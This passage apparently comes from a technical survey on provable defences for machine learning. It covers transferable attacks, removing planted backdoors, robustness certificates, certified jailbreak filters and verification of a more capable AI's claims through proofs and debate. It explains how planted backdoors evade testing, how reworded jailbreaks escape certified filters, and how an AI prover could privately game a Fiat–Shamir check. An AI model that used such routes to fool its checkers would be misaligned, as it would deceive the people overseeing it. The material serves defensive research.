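| Transferable attack | S | S |

Formally, the theorem promises this only for a certain share of input sizes, not for every large one.

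The proof starts with a contest between Alice, who makes watermarks, and Bob, who tries to answer the marked questions correctly or notice that he is being tested. Each can choose any circuit within their budget. The number of circuits is finite, so a theorem of John von Neumann guarantees that each player has a best way of choosing among them at random. If Bob's best strategy does well, he can use it as a defence. He trains a classifier, lets the attacker study it, answers the attacker's questions with his strategy, and raises an alarm if his answers often differ from the classifier's. If his best strategy does badly, Alice has questions that defeat him. These are a watermark if someone with her full budget could answer them, and otherwise a transferable attack.

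The square root comes from fitting a random strategy into a single circuit. There are roughly 2^(s·log s) circuits with s gates. Lipton and Young proved that choosing at random from a list of about s·log s of these circuits is nearly as good as the best strategy. A circuit that contains the whole list has about s²·log s gates.

Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: if a defence exists against an attacker with budget T, a budget of about T² is enough for it. A modern graphics processor performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If each counts as one unit of budget, defending against an attacker who uses one processor for one second would take 10³⁰ operations, enough to keep a million such processors busy for about 32 years. In cryptography, by contrast, a little extra work by the defender forces the attacker to do vastly more. Some tasks allow defences that need much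 less than T², as the signed-input classifier shows, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee one.

Głuch and colleagues also suggest that if a defence with budget T² fails, the task probably has a transferable attack. Such a failure is weak evidence, because the theorem concerns the best circuit of that size, and engineers can test only the few designs they think of. The proof doesn't show how to find the best circuit or how to determine which of the three possibilities a particular task has.

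### An attack that is cheaper than the defence

Głuch and colleagues use a task about points on a circle to show that transferable attacks can exist. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle in half, and the classifier has to determine which side a point is on. Half of all inputs give the point unencrypted, while the rest encrypt it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. When the input is encrypted, the answer is too.

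An attacker who has seen about 1/ε examples knows the line's position to within about ε. She picks a point within about ε of the line and encrypts it. To keep the mixture natural, she makes half of her questions ordinary unencrypted points.

Suppose ε is 1%. Ignoring constants, the attacker needs about 100 examples. A defender with a budget of around 10,000 locates the line ten times as accurately and gets only about 0.1% of natural inputs wrong. But all the attacker's encrypted points are close to the line, so the defender gets about 10% of those wrong, or 5% of all her questions. The encryption prevents him from noticing where the points are. The attacker can succeed with fewer resources because she can find hard questions without knowing their answers.

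The three-way theorem doesn't quite cover this example, because it applies to tasks with a single correct label, and here one answer can be encrypted in many ways. Głuch and colleagues also prove that every transferable attack requires some cryptographic hardness. Any such attack yields two sources of data that differ greatly but that no defender within the budget can tell apart. Cryptographers can normally build a pseudorandom generator from two such sources, but it is unclear whether they can here, because producing the data requires examples from the task.

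Simple tasks don't have transferable attacks. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines dividing a plane. Głuch and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension grows only polynomially, a defence of polynomial size can resist even attackers with unlimited computing power. They acknowledge that such bounds often fail to explain how deep neural networks perform, because the networks can represent so many functions.

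The defender's own limits matter more if the attacker also chooses the source of the inputs and their correct labels. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied hidden behaviour in this setting, with the input to be checked drawn at random. According to Głuch and colleagues, this work showed that a defender with unlimited computing power can protect exactly the families of functions that can be learned from a reasonable number of examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender can't protect the family of all polynomial-size circuits.

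A task can also have both a defence and a watermark, under different limits on computing power. In one example with a VC dimension of a million and an ε of 1%, making the watermark takes on the order of 100 million gates, but it resists only removers that use up to 10,000 gates.

### Detecting an attack or neutralising it

A defender who can't recognise an attack may still give the right answer. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting attacks with answering correctly despite them, in a game where the trainer is honest. Everyone runs in polynomial time, and the scarce resource is the number of examples each may draw.

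1. The trainer gives a model f to the attacker and may keep private notes for the defender.
2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds to the batch.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm. The attacker wins if f makes too many mistakes on the batch and no alarm goes off. In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies its own answers, and the attacker wins only if those answers contain too many mistakes and no alarm goes off. In both versions, alarms on natural inputs must be rare.

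For classification, a defender that can detect attacks can also neutralise them, and vice versa. A detector can neutralise attacks by passing on f's answers, because it raises an alarm whenever they contain too many mistakes. A defender that can neutralise attacks can detect them by comparing its own answers with f's and raising an alarm if more than a fraction 4ε of them differ. If f gets more than 7ε wrong and at most 4ε of the answers differ, more than 3ε of the defender's own answers must be wrong, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

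The comparison doesn't work for generative tasks. Two good summaries of the same article almost never match word for word, so the detector would raise an alarm on nearly everything.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks, no other method of detection works either. They use the earlier task with levels, where the attacker turns the model's own answers into a question too hard for the model and encrypts that question. If the trainer draws K examples, detection fails even when the detector may draw polynomially many more and the attacker may draw only a fixed number. Mitigation still works with about √K fresh examples.

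The proof assumes three cryptographic tools exist. Strongly unforgeable signatures prevent anyone from making a second signature on a message that already has one. This matters because the levels count different signatures on the same message. The task's zero-knowledge proofs must be succinct, meaning short and quick to check. Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption hides a question's level but allows limited decryption, so the attacker can check that the model fails on the encrypted question.

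The defender succeeds because the attacker has studied a weaker model than the one that answers. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the trainer could draw the extra examples in advance and keep them secret. But the game ends after one batch. If an attacker could feed the stronger model its own answers, the attacker could reach an even higher level, and the defender would need more examples to match it.

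### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

When the trainer is dishonest, the defender can't rely on private notes from training. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The supplier has secretly built the model so that a small change to a return, such as writing "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", gets it approved. The authority may have no way to detect this, but it may still be able to remove the behaviour.

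Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, meaning that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To find the answer for a given input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through that input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs. If the model outputs 70 at position 20 and 100 at position 30, the correct answer at position 10 should be 40, even if the model would output something else there.

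The defender chooses the two points so that each one, on its own, is a typical random input. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers around any particular input, but the model has to be accurate on nearly all typical inputs. The defender can check this accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples. The answers at both points are therefore probably good, and repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad pair. Randomized smoothing doesn't protect against this supplier, because it queries points near the original input, and the supplier can corrupt all of them.

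Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of coordinates in the input, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently accurate model, including models from suppliers with unlimited computing power. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 coordinates, the theorem guarantees answers to within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.

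A second method handles yes-or-no labels when the correct function is a weighted sum of parity functions and every nonzero weight has absolute value at least τ. The defender queries the model to find which parity functions have nonzero weights, then estimates those weights from its own examples. The defender finds the same functions from any accurate enough model, so the supplier's choices have almost no effect on the final classifier.

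Querying the suspect model can help a computationally limited defender a great deal. Cryptographers believe that learning a parity function from noisy random examples is infeasible, but a defender who can query a mostly accurate model at chosen inputs can find the function quickly. The theorem requires very high accuracy, however. For decision trees that reach an answer after at most six yes-or-no questions about 64 features, τ is 1/32, and the model can be wrong on no more than about seven inputs in a million. The model in the tax example is wrong 10% of the time.

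Both methods need structure because they infer the answer at one input from answers at others. If each input's label were random and independent, answers at other inputs would carry no information about it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for such labels, querying the supplier's model gives the defender essentially no advantage over collecting random examples and learning from scratch. Their methods also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Tax returns and photographs are not spread this way, and nobody has shown that their correct labels have the required structure.

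### Constructed tasks and trained systems

One objection is that nobody trains models on encrypted points or collections of signatures. Głuch and colleagues reply that their use of cryptography "is not coincidental", since every transferable attack implies some cryptographic hardness. Their three-way theorem also covers every learnable two-label task, and the artificial example only shows that transferable attacks are possible. Głuch and Goldwasser argue that their setting matches the industry trend towards using more computation when a model answers. Goldwasser and colleagues more cautiously call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on real models.

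These replies defend the theorems, but they don't show that trained systems behave like the examples. Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, but to count as transferable attacks in Głuch and colleagues' sense, they would also have to be indistinguishable from natural images to every defender within the computing budget.

Gluch and Goldwasser discuss the conjecture that every task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. If this is true, and people are learners with limited resources, some attacks should fool people too. Researchers have made images that fool people who have little time to look. The task with levels refutes the version of the conjecture in which the attack must also work on models trained with about √K more examples, but the version in which all models have the same resources remains open.

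The 2022 result on undetectable behaviour concerns a trainer who deliberately builds cryptography into a model. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident. But it means a buyer can't rule out deliberate tampering by testing the finished model, however carefully. The buyer needs either evidence about how the supplier trained the model or a way of removing hidden behaviour that suits the task.

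The result on filters likewise rules out a general guarantee, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular filter will fail. Developers still have to measure that by attacking the filter.

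## Certificates that hold however much the attacker computes

A defence that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate is a proof, for a single input, that no change within a stated distance alters the classifier's label. The proof covers every such change, so it holds however the attacker searches and however long the search takes.

A certifying program is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it also certifies every input that is in fact safe. Completeness takes a lot of computation because the program has to rule out every possible attack on a safe input. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that exact checking of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no method can always do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Practical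 programs therefore guarantee only soundness, and an image they don't certify may or may not have a misclassified image near it.

### Carrying a range through the network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest sound method. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

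The network answers "A" if the score s = h₁ − 2h₂ is positive, and "B" otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and s is 0.5, so the answer is "A". If an attacker may change each input by up to 0.05, the method takes three steps.

1. x₁ lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and x₂ between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 1.4 and 1.6, and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. s is therefore at least 1.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is always "A".

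If the attacker may change each input by 0.1, h₁ is at least 1.3 and h₂ is at most 0.7. The lower limit on s is then −0.1, so the method can't certify the input, even though no attack exists. The attacker has to lower x₁ to 0.9 to bring h₁ down to 1.3, and raise x₁ to 1.1 to bring h₂ up to 0.7. It can't do both at once, so the lowest score it can reach is 0.1. The method certifies changes up to about 0.083, while the network withstands changes up to 0.125.

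In a deep network, this slack grows from layer to layer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) notes that methods based on convex relaxation, which track some of the links between neurons, generally give tighter bounds but take too much time or memory for complex networks. Training the network to keep its ranges narrow also reduces the slack, but tends to limit what the network can learn.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

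A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If L is 1 and an attacker moves an image by 0.2, the network's list of scores moves by at most 0.2. Suppose the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin M. The attacker closes that gap with the least movement by lowering the winning score and raising the runner-up equally, so no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the label.

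Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, but L must be known and small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. One is an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2, which an attacker can erase by changing the photograph by about 0.07, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The other, built to have L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

The constants of successive layers multiply. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 2 give an upper limit of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which makes the certificate useless. Designers therefore build every layer so that it can't stretch distances, for instance by using matrices that only rotate or reflect their input. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters by adjusting such matrices directly during training while keeping them rotations or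 reflections.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and requires no knowledge of its internals. It classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and answers with the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much robustness this provides.

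Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. That is 163 on the 0 to 255 scale commonly used for pixel values. An attacker could change one number by 163, or each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 0.42.

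The formula holds because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the classifier's label changes along a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, the cloud's centre is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from that boundary. Moving the image by 0.5 leaves 61% of the copies on the winning side, and moving it by 0.64 leaves half. Any other classifier with the same p_A gives the winning label to at least as many copies. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from these probabilities alone.

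Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate a lower limit on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 kinds of object, took 110 seconds on one graphics card. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

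A 99.9% confidence level means that up to one attempt in 1,000 may produce a false certificate, so the number of attempts matters again. But the defender can greatly reduce this risk by raising the confidence level, much as lengthening a key makes it harder to guess. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63 at 99.9% confidence. Reducing the permitted chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸ lowers the radius only to 0.61 and requires no extra runs of the network.

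Certifying larger radii takes far more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Ten million copies would raise that limit only to about 4.8σ. The defender can add more noise instead, but the classifier then makes more mistakes.

### What the proof costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. As *LiST* (2026) explains, it is a lower limit on a network's true accuracy under attack, while accuracy against known attacks is an upper limit. The largest CIFAR model of Hu and colleagues, trained partly on synthetic images, has these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object:

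| Largest straight-line change, on the 0 to 255 scale | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7% | 63.6% |
| 36 | 81.7% | 55.2% |
| 72 | 68.6% | 39.2% |
| 108 | 55.8% | 28.3% |

For comparison, Zekai Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that an adversarially trained network kept about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against known attacks with changes of up to 128 units. Proven accuracy is thus roughly 30 percentage points lower at these distances, although the two figures come from different networks and a better attack could lower the 85%.

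The 74% accuracy mentioned earlier isn't directly comparable, because its budget of 8 per pixel value allows changes of up to 443 units in straight-line distance. A straight-line certificate covering all of those changes would need a radius four times the largest in the table. More data could narrow the gap somewhat. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

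On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36 units and, with a separately trained network, 22.4% at 255 units. Randomized smoothing had reached 37% at 255 units in 2019, measured on 500 images. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised its certified accuracy at half that radius from 49% to 71% by removing the noise with an image generator before classifying. Smoothing therefore certifies far more images against larger changes, if the defender can run the network thousands of times per image and accept a small chance of error.

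### Checking inputs as they arrive

These accuracies describe clean test images, but a deployed system may receive images that an attacker has already changed. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that a certificate is still useful there, because the distance between two images is the same in either direction. If the system certifies the image it received at a radius of 36, and the attacker changed the original by no more than 36, the original is inside the certified region and the system would give it the same label.

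Suppose the CIFAR-10 network above rejects every image that it can't certify at 36 units. An attacker who can change an image by at most 36 units can then obtain a wrong label only if the network already mislabelled the original, which happens for 7.3% of images. In the security game from the first section, rejecting an unchanged image also counts as a failure, so the adversarial risk is 18.3%. This limit holds however much the attacker computes, whereas the limit for signed inputs relies on a hardness assumption.

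An attacker can still make the system reject images. If the original has a certified radius of 40 units, a change of 36 may leave a radius of only 4. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns about this use of certificates. The defender can guarantee an answer only for originals certified at 72 units, which reduces the share of images that get a correct label under any such attack to 68.6%.

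### Large changes that people overlook

A certificate gives no protection against a change larger than its radius, and people may not notice a large change. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for smooth changes that kept the balance of colours, such as a gradual darkening across the picture. Such changes can be very large in straight-line distance and still look natural. The researchers also averaged the attack over hundreds of noisy copies of the picture, so that the smoothed classifier would vote for the wrong label by a wide margin.

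In one case, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius. The certificate was valid because every image within that radius of the altered one also got the label "hook", but it proved only that the label was stable, not that it was correct.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. A defender who took a large radius as a sign of an unaltered image would have trusted the altered ones more. On ImageNet with the same noise, however, the altered images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61.

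### Rounding errors and random numbers

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search for images that are inside the certified radius but get a different label because of rounding. When ordinary software measured the size of the change, the search succeeded for over half of a set of random linear classifiers and 15% of the time on a small MNIST network. Both rates should be zero. Computing each value as a range, and rounding the range outwards so that it always contains the exact value, prevents the problem.

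Other errors come from the certifying program. One popular way to estimate a Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early gets too small a constant and certifies too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one such program that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded far more often than the certified share would allow. They also caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the process.

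Another weakness of randomized smoothing is that it needs random noise the attacker can't predict. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states this condition explicitly: the defender draws new noise for each query, and the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the change. If the attacker could predict the noise, it would know which noisy copies the classifier would see. It could then look for a change that fools the classifier on most of them, and a theorem about random noise would not rule out such a change.

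The noise usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, so the certificate again depends on a computational assumption. As with encryption, a good generator is enough against efficient attackers, but an unlimited attacker could work out the seed and predict the noise. The generators in machine-learning software may not be secure even against efficient attackers. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023), the generator in PyTorch, a widely used library, relies on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed.

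Dahiya and colleagues tested a different attack, in which the attacker tampers with the generator in advance. They changed one bit in every 64, which made the certification procedure misjudge robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's recommended randomness tests. A defender can avoid both problems with a cryptographic generator from a trusted source, or with physical randomness if the guarantee has to hold against attackers with unlimited computing power.

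### Certificates for language models

Bell-curve noise doesn't suit text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Certificates for language models instead assume a limit on how many tokens or characters the attacker may add or change. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects a filter meant to recognise harmful requests. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on the full request and the 20 shortened versions. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of them.

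One of these versions is the original request without the attacker's suffix. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it past the filter, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

The method also covers tokens added elsewhere, but it then needs many more checks. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a 100-token message requires about 1,800 checks. If the added tokens may be scattered, the number exceeds 10²⁰. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes are independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages.

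The guarantee covers tokens added to a request that the filter recognises, but it doesn't cover the same request reworded or translated into another language. Deleting tokens from the new version doesn't recover the original, so catching it depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording, which only testing can show.

SmoothLLM, an adaptation of randomized smoothing, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents its certificate, which assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. If the attack fails on each altered copy with probability 80%, it fails on a majority of 11 copies 98.8% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption so that the suffix only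 has to fail with high probability.

The assumption is plausible for the gibberish that automated searches produce, but it fails for an attacker who invents a convincing story, because a few typing errors don't make the story less convincing. The certificate therefore covers only attacks that stop working when a few characters change.

Later work varies how the copies are made. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random parts of the user's message but leaves the developer's instructions intact. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any defence of this kind. Brau and colleagues also describe a certificate for text classifiers that needs a single run and holds for up to a certain number of edits.

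The number of edits to a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses it, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. A certificate covering all paraphrases of a harmful request would need a definition of "same meaning" that a program could check, and nobody has one. The networks behind chatbots are also hard to certify because their attention layers, which relate each token to the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no network of this type with certified radii comparable to those of image classifiers.

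### Certificates against efficient attackers only

Garg and colleagues observed that research on certificates always assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. They suggested certificates that hold only against efficient attackers, which might give better bounds for existing methods such as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, such certificates could recover at most the gap of roughly 30 percentage points.

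Some images in that gap probably have no errors nearby, but the certifying program is too crude to prove it, as in the two-neuron example with changes of 0.1. A better program could certify these images without a hardness assumption. Other images may have nearby errors that known attacks miss. To certify those images, the defender would have to show that the errors are hard to find, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

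A certificate for one photograph and one network can't just guarantee that no fast program will find an error, because if an error exists, a one-line program can print it. The certificate would have to come with a reduction, like Rogaway's for hash functions or the one for signed inputs. For unsigned photographs or text, nobody appears to have published a certificate that uses computational hardness to cover larger changes than an information-theoretic one could.

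Randomized smoothing with a cryptographic generator comes closest. It works on natural photographs, relies on a separate and well-studied assumption, and comes with a reduction that turns attacks on it into tests of the generator. But the assumption only removes the defender's need to collect physical randomness, and the certified radius is no larger than with truly random noise.

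## Checking claims made by a more capable AI

A certificate protects a classifier from people who change its inputs, but an AI can also be the attacker, for example by reporting a false result that its users can't work out for themselves. The AI may be much better at mathematics than its checker. For some tasks this doesn't matter, because checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, and the checker can use coin flips that the AI can't predict.

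### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, by the usual method takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² when n is 10,000. Suppose an AI reports that their product is C. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without repeating the calculation.

1. Flip n coins to make a random list r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
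3. Multiply C by r, and accept the claim if the two results match.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² steps, so a round takes about 3n², or 300 million.

If AB = C, the results always match. If not, C has a wrong entry, say in row i and column j. Suppose the checker flips coin j last. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by the size of the error, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most ½. This bound holds however the AI chose C, so unlimited computing power doesn't help the AI pass a false claim.

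After 20 rounds, each with new coin flips, a false claim passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Together, the rounds take less than 1% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

An AI that can submit false claims without limit will eventually get one accepted. With 20 rounds of checking, the chance is at most about 0.1% for 1,000 false claims, but it could be as high as 61% for a million. With 40 rounds, the chance for a million false claims falls below one in a million. Adding 20 rounds has much the same effect as lengthening a key by 20 bits, but it doesn't rely on a hardness assumption. The checker can also stop accepting claims from the AI after the first failure. A correct product never fails the check, so this rule can't penalize an AI for a true claim, though it does penalize honest mistakes.

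The AI must not know the coins when it chooses C. If it knew that r was (1, 1), it could change a correct row (5, 3) to (6, 2) and still pass, because both rows add up to 8. Reusing the same 20 secret lists is also dangerous, because once one false claim passed, the AI would have an error that passes every time.

### Proofs and arguments

Freivalds' test is a simple case of an interactive proof, a concept that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. It is sound, with soundness error s, if for every false claim and every prover, including provers with unlimited computing power,

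Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ s

The guarantee here covers each false claim separately, rather than being an average over random models and inputs as in the security game for classifiers. The one-line program that prints a bad input isn't a problem here, because no program can contain the results of coins the verifier hasn't flipped yet.

A verifier can check some claims that have no known short written proof by asking the prover questions. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 1,000 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice,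 so any prover is right only half the time.

The survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Some of these problems probably take exponential time to solve. *iSMC* (2026) notes that interaction has this power only if the verifier uses randomness. A prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary written proof.

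An interactive argument has a weaker guarantee because it holds only against polynomial-time provers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this as trading security for efficiency. Joe Kilian's 1992 method is an example of this trade.

1. The prover writes a very long proof in a special format, in which any proof of a false claim has errors in many places.
2. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value of perhaps 256 bits remains. It sends this value to the verifier.
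3. The verifier asks for a few random entries. The prover sends them with the hashes that link them to the value it has already sent.

For a proof with a billion entries, the hashes needed to check one entry take less than a kilobyte, and the verifier never has to receive the entries it doesn't check. But a prover who can find collisions in the hash function can wait to see which entries the verifier asks for before choosing their values, and can then get any claim accepted, even a false one.

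Zero-knowledge arguments also hide data, so a company could use one to show that its model produced a certain output without revealing the model's parameters. Interactive proofs can be zero-knowledge too, but cryptographers believe that no general method can both hide the data from an unlimited verifier and stop an unlimited prover from cheating.

A prover can produce an argument alone, for anyone to check later, by replacing the verifier's random questions with a hash of its own messages. This technique is called Fiat–Shamir. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that the resulting argument then depends on computational hardness. In Freivalds' test, the AI would calculate the 20 lists by hashing A, B and C. It could privately try about a million false versions of C until one passed, and the checker would never see the failed attempts. To prevent this,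 the checker would need something like 128 lists.

Arguments are riskier when the prover is an AI that may be good at cryptanalysis, because the party with the most to gain from breaking the hash function may also be the most able to break it. A checker can avoid this risk by using an interactive proof, if one is practical.

### Models that prove their answers

Knowing that a model is right 90% of the time doesn't tell its user whether a particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to prove each answer to a fixed verifier written by people. For every input and every prover, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's success at convincing the verifier is measured as an average over inputs, because training can't guarantee that a model always succeeds. If the verifier accepts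 a share β of the model's answers, then at least a share β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

In their experiment, the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof consists of two more whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

- 53 divides both 212 and 159.
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides the sum in the second check, so none can be larger than 53. No proof of a wrong answer can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

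Amit and colleagues trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none given |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

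For the last model, a user can be certain of 96% of the answers. About two thirds of the remaining answers are also correct, but the user can't tell which. Training with rewards took over a month on one graphics card, while training runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers that needed more intermediate steps than they had seen in training, so they hadn't just learned to copy out the standard procedure.

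The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but it didn't test interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks questions. Each new task also needs its own verifier and trained model. Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted training on a verifier's feedback, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such training often uses answer keys or software tests, which help a model improve but can't guarantee that its answer to a new question is correct.

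Other researchers have tried training verifiers instead of writing them by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains both the prover and the verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a verifier learned from correct examples can avoid accepting any faulty reasoning. It may reject some correct reasoning, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of examples. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, which is enormous for neural networks.

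*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an existing language model as the verifier. Near the limits of its ability, such a model may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones. The paper therefore does not claim formal soundness and only measures how well the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

### Debate between two AI systems

Many important claims have no formal definition of correctness. For example, a person has to judge whether a contract says what the client wants, and one misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A lawyer could check every clause of one contract, but not of the thousands that an AI might write during training.

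Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Shamir's theorem fails when a calculation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Suppose a result depends on a million unpredictable answers, and one wrong answer would change it. A verifier facing a single prover would have to check all of them, but in a debate, a second AI can point out the wrong answer for the verifier to check.

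*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates in which both the honest debater and the judge have limited computing power. In the simplest version, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If every step is right, there is no error to find, but a wrong conclusion requires at least one wrong step, which an honest second debater can find by redoing the work.

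The honest debater's running time is only slightly longer than the time needed to solve the problem, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the reasoning is. This version lets the judge question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. Without these copies, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation. This takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps, but the judge must be able to read the calculation's whole memory at a given moment.

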